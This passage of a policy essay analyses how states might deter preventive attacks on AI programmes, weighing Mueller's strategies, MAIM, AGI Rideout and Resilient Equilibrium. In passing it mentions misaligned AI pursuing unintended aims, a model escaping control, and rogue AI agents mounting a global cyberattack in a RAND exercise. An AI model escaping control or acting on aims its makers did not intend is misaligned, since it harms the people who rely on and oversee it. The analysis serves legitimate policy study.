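The 2006 study already counted some acts short of war, and the new definition adds software manipulation, coercive threats against researchers or investors, and psychological warfare. The more important change is that the attacker no longer has to be trying to avoid a later attack. A conflict need only be possible, and Mueller includes leaders who fear losing their country's position as a leading power. He also includes a state that already has AGI and attacks to keep its advantage, citing Burdette and Hiwot Demelash's paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced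 Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under the 2006 definition, an attack purely to preserve a monopoly would not qualify. Read literally, the new wording would even cover Pearl Harbor, which the earlier study excluded.

The looser definition suits AI, where the most likely attack may be corrupted code. However, it makes the historical record less useful, because the rarity of preemptive and preventive wars is little evidence of how often states would resort to sabotage that they expect to keep secret.

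Mueller also points out that China's leaders may have no interest in attacking. They might let the Americans reach AGI first, steal or copy what they could, and count on using the technology better. China would then put espionage first, because sabotage would damage research it hoped to exploit. China's leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private American company. Mazarr reports that, by most accounts, Chinese experts don't see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching and consider wide adoption as important as having the best model. But Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing would reject any agreement to slow AI development that left it permanently in second place.

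### Three beliefs

The threshold formula shows how much depends on what leaders believe. Take the 40% threshold from the earlier example. For AI, the chance of harm to compare with it is the product of three beliefs:

- the rival will reach AGI
- if it does, its lead will be decisive
- if the lead is decisive, the rival will use it against us

Suppose one government puts these probabilities at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. The chance of harm is then 10%, and the government should wait. Another government, looking at the same rival and technology, puts them at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. It estimates a 65% chance of harm and should attack. If the second government came to think a decisive lead was only 50% likely, its estimate would fall to 36%, just under the threshold.

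These numbers are invented to show the reasoning, and 40% is not a general rule. Sabotage that costs little and stays secret would lower the threshold. The calculation also leaves out the danger that the rival loses control of its AI, which would raise the total. But that danger need not lead to an attack. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race as a game and finds that adding risks such as misuse and misalignment, where an AI pursues aims its makers did not intend, could create conditions for cooperation.

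**Will the rival reach AGI?** Mueller assumed that AGI would not appear before the 2030s and that armies and economies would need more than a few years to absorb it. Miles Brundage, in the same volume by Kreps and colleagues, expected AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI also writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. AI does not yet improve itself autonomously, which is part of Mueller's definition of AGI, but his assumption about timing looks less likely to hold than it did in 2025. His argument doesn't depend much on the date, because he thinks leaders' expectations matter more than the actual rate of progress.

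The strongest public models are American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. The leading laboratories have stronger unreleased models, so a government comparing public models can't be sure how large the gap is.

**Would a lead be decisive?** Wildeford criticizes MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he and a co-author doubted that either country could gain a decisive advantage when the two were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a recursion could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so neither side would have a single moment of supremacy. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* points out that winning the race guarantees no economic or military benefit unless the winner knows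 how to turn better AI into results.

The political scientist James Fearon, also in Kreps and colleagues, makes the most detailed argument against the idea that AGI would give a state a decisive military lead. He argues that AGI could end mutual nuclear vulnerability only by enabling a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or by providing a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions, so even a very intelligent machine could not reliably estimate the odds of success. The enemy could use decoys to make a strike harder, and could get around missile defences by delivering weapons in other ways.

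Fearon's example is North Korea. It has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If he is right, the United States reaching AGI first would not make China conquerable, and the main reason for a desperate attack would disappear.

Fearon's argument is limited to states with well-prepared nuclear forces, and it mainly concerns invasion and coercion over vital interests. He accepts that AGI could help a state seize less vital territory, and that better targeting could help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan. He also accepts that a threat to nuclear forces could set off an expensive and dangerous arms race before the threatened state restored its deterrent. Most importantly, his argument is about what AGI could do, but leaders will act on their beliefs about it, so a government that wrongly believed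 its deterrent was about to fail could still attack. Fearon thinks such a deliberate first strike is unlikely, and that the greater danger is mutual fear in a crisis that has already begun.

His reasoning also weakens the threat behind MAIM. If nuclear deterrence survives AGI, it protects the leading state's data centres from large attacks too, so a rival would probably have to rely on smaller, more deniable sabotage.

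Hendrycks and Khoja think no powerful state could safely assume that a rival would not use a lead in AI against it. They say an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. Mueller is less willing to treat hostility as fixed. He finds it odd that people who predict dramatic technological change often assume that relations between Washington and Beijing will stay the same, although both countries will probably have new leaders before AGI arrives. But he also takes from Burdette and Demelash the possibility that the winner of an AI race might attack to protect its monopoly, which gives the losing side a reason to expect hostility.

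## How attacks on AI programs might be averted

In RAND's 2006 study, Mueller and his co-authors wrote mostly about first strikes by the United States, but they also considered preemptive attacks against it. They reasoned that an enemy that expects ruin whether or not it attacks has little to lose, so the threat of retaliation may not stop it from striking first. Its target therefore needs defences that can make the strike fail. A government that expected to lose the AI race for good might also think it had little to lose by attacking.

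In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller sorts the ways of averting an attack on an AI programme into three strategies, which he calls "protect and preempt", "threaten and respond" and "reassure and reward". They roughly match three older categories in deterrence theory: deterrence by denial, which makes an attack unlikely to succeed; deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation; and positive inducements, which make peace more attractive. Mueller writes mainly about the United States and China deterring each other, but he thinks most of the analysis also applies to other attackers, even AI companies that might sabotage their rivals.

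### Protect and preempt

A government can intercept attacks before they reach their targets, or use concealment and decoys to make the targets hard to find. It can also harden the targets, though the measures differ for data centres facing missiles, software facing hackers and researchers facing assassins or bribes. Spare capacity, some of it in allied countries, lets a programme survive the loss of any one site.

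These defences don't depend on anyone believing a threat or a promise, because they are already in place when the adversary decides whether to attack. But the defender has to pay for them in advance, and the attack may never come. Security checks and duplicate facilities also slow research down. As Mueller notes, the delay looks most serious to people who put a high value on reaching AGI first, so the governments with the most to protect may be the most reluctant to adopt these defences.

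Protecting only part of an AI program may be of little use, because an attacker will look for the weakest target among the chip factories, power lines, data centres, the models themselves and the people who build them. Guarding a building well, for example, does not protect badly secured software.

Denial also works poorly against attacks that cost the attacker little. Almost everything in conventional war is expensive, but Mueller points out that some attacks on AI would not be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that wrecking a rival's training run is worth 1,000 to the attacker. A missile strike that costs 300, including its likely consequences, makes sense only if its chance of success is above 30%. A cyberattack that costs 1 makes sense at anything above 0.1%, and the attacker can try again if it fails.

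The "preempt" part of the strategy involves destroying an adversary's means of attack before it can use them, or even before it has developed them. Mueller acknowledges that this amounts to launching preventive attacks of one's own. Between the United States and China, such attacks could lead to a major war, and they would give the other side a new reason to strike.

### Threaten and respond

Threats of retaliation can be cheaper than defences, especially for the United States, which already pays for armed forces designed to fight China. But an attack on an AI programme would probably rely on hackers, agents or missiles and put few troops at risk. The defender therefore has to threaten the attacking country itself with greater harm than the loss of its AI programme.

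Nuclear weapons make threats of retaliation believable when the attack is large, because even a small chance of nuclear retaliation is frightening. Crippling the whole American AI industry by physical force would take far more than a few strikes with low casualties. Mueller thinks American nuclear and conventional forces do much to discourage an attack on that scale, and that China's forces do the same for China. But nobody would expect a nuclear response to a corrupted training run. The threshold for nuclear retaliation is somewhere between these two cases, and even the victim's leaders may not know in advance where.

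Leaders who threaten more limited punishments have to work harder to be believed. They can make public commitments that would be embarrassing to abandon, or put data centres near civilian populations so that an attack looks more likely to escalate. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, instead recommends building data centres far from cities. Having more people nearby makes an attack less likely but also makes it worse if it happens.

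A precise red line can make a threat more credible, but it also shows an adversary how far it can safely go. A vaguer warning might keep the adversary further away. Leaders dislike binding themselves, and Mueller notes that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats in the past decade. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes two documents for the United States. One is a detailed, largely classified plan for how officials could respond to attacks on AI infrastructure or the theft of models, with options including sanctions and diplomatic penalties. The other is a short public statement that is deliberately less specific. This approach keeps adversaries uncertain, but a secret plan does little to bind the leaders who made it.

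All such threats depend on **attribution**, which means working out who carried out an attack. No state could bomb American data centres anonymously, because American sensors would detect the attack and very few countries could mount one. Hacking, sabotage and assassination are much easier to deny.

Getting better at identifying attackers can deter an attack more than threatening a harsher penalty. Suppose the victim threatens a penalty of 1,000 for the cheap cyberattack described above. If the attacker sees a 10% chance that the victim will identify it, and a 50% chance that the victim will then retaliate, the threat adds only 50 to the expected cost. The attack still makes sense if its chance of success is above about 5%. If the chance of identification were 80%, the attacker would need a chance of success above 40%.

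AI may make that work harder. In a crisis exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and identifying who was responsible emerged as a key need. A government in that position could blame a rival state for an attack that no state had ordered.

Mueller suggests that attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage. But Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that a shortage of human experts has been the main limit on what cyberattacks can achieve strategically, and that AI is removing that limit. If so, an attack that is easy to deny could still do great harm. AI should also help defenders, and Fearon, writing in the same volume as Mueller, thinks the net effect is unclear when both sides have AGI.

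### Reassure and reward

A government that finds peace intolerable may attack even when its chances are poor. Mueller's example is Japan, which started a disastrous war with the United States in 1941 after the United States cut off its oil. Japanese leaders decided that fighting a much stronger country was better than slow decline. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the race to AGI might feel similarly desperate.

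The earlier threshold formula shows why threats alone may fail. In the original example, the threshold for striking was 40%. A threat that lowers the value of striking from −40 to −60 raises that threshold to 60%. But if the value of peace also falls, from 0 to −30, the threshold drops to about 43%, which cancels most of the threat's effect.

The comparison with Japan isn't exact. Japan was desperate largely because of its own war of conquest in China, so the United States could hardly have reassured it without abandoning the Chinese. Offering China a share in the benefits of AI need not harm a third party in that way.

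The rewards could include joint AI development, technology exchanges between companies, and enough openness to ease suspicions about American ambitions. Even a multinational project that left China out might help, if Beijing thought America's allies would restrain Washington. For now, Mueller expects reassurance to work better with other countries than between Washington and Beijing.

Reputations change slowly because a suspicious government can nearly always find some action or remark that confirms its fears, and it will trust actions over words. Racing towards AGI makes such a government harder to reassure, but Mueller warns that holding back might not change many minds either.

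Another way to reassure a rival is to leave one's own AI infrastructure open to attack, as the MAIM proposal suggests. This works only if the rival believes it could do enough damage to deter bad behaviour. A few nuclear warheads can do that, but sabotaging a few data centres might not. American AI is also spread across many sites and several private companies, so making it vulnerable enough would be difficult.

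Rewards need to be credible just as much as threats do, since a government can abandon an agreement or cut off trade. Mueller says they work best when the benefits are continuous but depend on good behaviour, and when neither side has much to gain by cheating. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model specification, a document setting out how an AI system should behave. But current training methods sometimes fail to produce the intended behaviour, and researchers would have to solve several technical problems before countries could prove such claims about their AI systems to one another.

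### Choosing between them

A government will probably want something from each strategy, but the strategies conflict. It can't maximise protection and also stay vulnerable enough to reassure its rival. Sharing technology may reduce hostility while making the rival better at attacking. Punishment requires forces that can attack effectively, and these frighten the other side. If a government sabotages its rival's military AI and is found out, the rival may conclude that war is coming.

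Most ways of protecting an AI programme add little offensive power, so they shouldn't make a rival much less secure. Mueller considers better attribution of attacks unequivocally desirable. It makes retaliation more credible and reduces the danger of retaliating against the wrong country.

Mueller first recommends **reducing the vulnerabilities** that might tempt an adversary to attack. The size and variety of the American AI industry already help. He wants teams to look for weaknesses as an attacker would, since the most serious ones may not be obvious.

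The second suggestion is that the leading country should **avoid overselling AGI's military power** when its rival is insecure. This requires almost no resources and addresses the beliefs that could lead to an attack, but Washington has limited control over how AGI is promoted. Companies and individuals seeking AI investment have strong reasons to make large claims, and they influence public expectations more than the government does.

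The third is to **talk with China** about reducing risks and using AI for mutual benefit, which Mueller expects to improve relations at least a little. Such talks have become easier since he wrote. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

### AGI Rideout and Resilient Equilibrium

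Frelinger and Mueller put protection at the centre of AGI Rideout, the strategy they proposed in April 2026. They think an all-out race is dangerous for the United States and is driven by the expectation that the winner will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They drew on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The name recalls one of these, the building of nuclear forces that could ride out a first strike and still retaliate, which left the enemy little reason to launch one.

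They propose that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less and research could continue. They also propose that it develop ways to counter adversaries' AI-enabled military capabilities as these evolve, so that a new weapon would be less likely to encourage aggression. According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog review, they want a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI for this work, with coordination through the existing Strategic Capabilities Office.

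Frelinger and Mueller propose resilience to help the United States avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it. According to the review, they object that a plan to sprint for AGI relies on five assumptions: the United States gets there first, the benefits come quickly, rivals don't attack, the advantage lasts, and society copes with the disruption. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be only about a third. Resilience would be useful even if most of these assumptions were false.

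The nuclear comparison is imperfect because a data centre that survives a first strike can only keep running, not retaliate as a surviving missile could. Resilient AI therefore deters by denial, and any punishment has to come from other forces.

Mazarr includes that punishment in his own alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. He thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because peace then depended on neither side being able to escape retaliation, while MAIM would make the threat of striking first permanent. Under his plan, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, invest enough to avoid ever falling decisively behind, and preserve a range of ways to retaliate.

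Resilience is the most important part of Mazarr's plan, and he applies it to the whole of society, including infrastructure, disaster recovery and public training. He expects AI to bring many separate dangers, such as terrorists designing a pathogen or a model escaping control, and attacks on another country's data centres would do little about most of them. The promises of restraint he proposes go further than anything in Frelinger and Mueller's summary of their strategy, but they are hard to rely on because a state could break them by secret sabotage. He accepts that promises alone would not be enough.

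Both plans face the objection that AI might improve itself too quickly for anyone to adapt. The review argues that withstanding the transition might then only postpone defeat. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, the loser would still be safe from conquest, but resilience could not keep it from falling far behind economically.

The review also calls it contradictory to doubt that spies can tell when a rival is close to AGI while relying on a new intelligence centre to spot dangerous uses of AI. But the two tasks are different, since a new weapon usually leaves more evidence than progress in a laboratory. A false alarm also matters less under Rideout, where it leads to an unnecessary countermeasure, than under MAIM, where it could lead to an attack.

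### Cost, companies and the view from Beijing

Frelinger and Mueller call their strategy relatively low-cost, according to *Analytical Evaluation Report*, which questions this because dispersal, duplicate facilities, new agencies and protection for staff would all take money and engineers away from AI development. The report gives no cost estimate, and the cost would vary greatly with the measures chosen. Securing software and keeping backups is much cheaper than burying data centres. Some of the spending would be useful even without an attack. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience and risk management should be central to a competitive national AI strategy.

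Resistance from companies may be a bigger obstacle than the total cost. Mueller warns that American AI firms can resist sacrificing efficiency if the government hasn't convinced them of the need. A firm that pays for extra protection may fall behind a competitor that doesn't, while everyone benefits from the lower risk of war. Firms therefore have reason to spend too little unless the government pays part of the cost or holds them all to the same requirements.

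Protecting its AI programme might also make the leading country look more threatening. The review suggests that Beijing could see hardened data centres as preparation for a bid for dominance. Mueller would reply that such defences can't hurt China. But if Chinese leaders were counting on sabotage as their last way to stop an American monopoly, hardening would remove that option, and they might attack before the work was finished. Israel faced the same kind of deadline at Osirak. The danger is greatest if the United States visibly rushes to harden its programme when AGI seems close, which is a reason to start early and proceed steadily.
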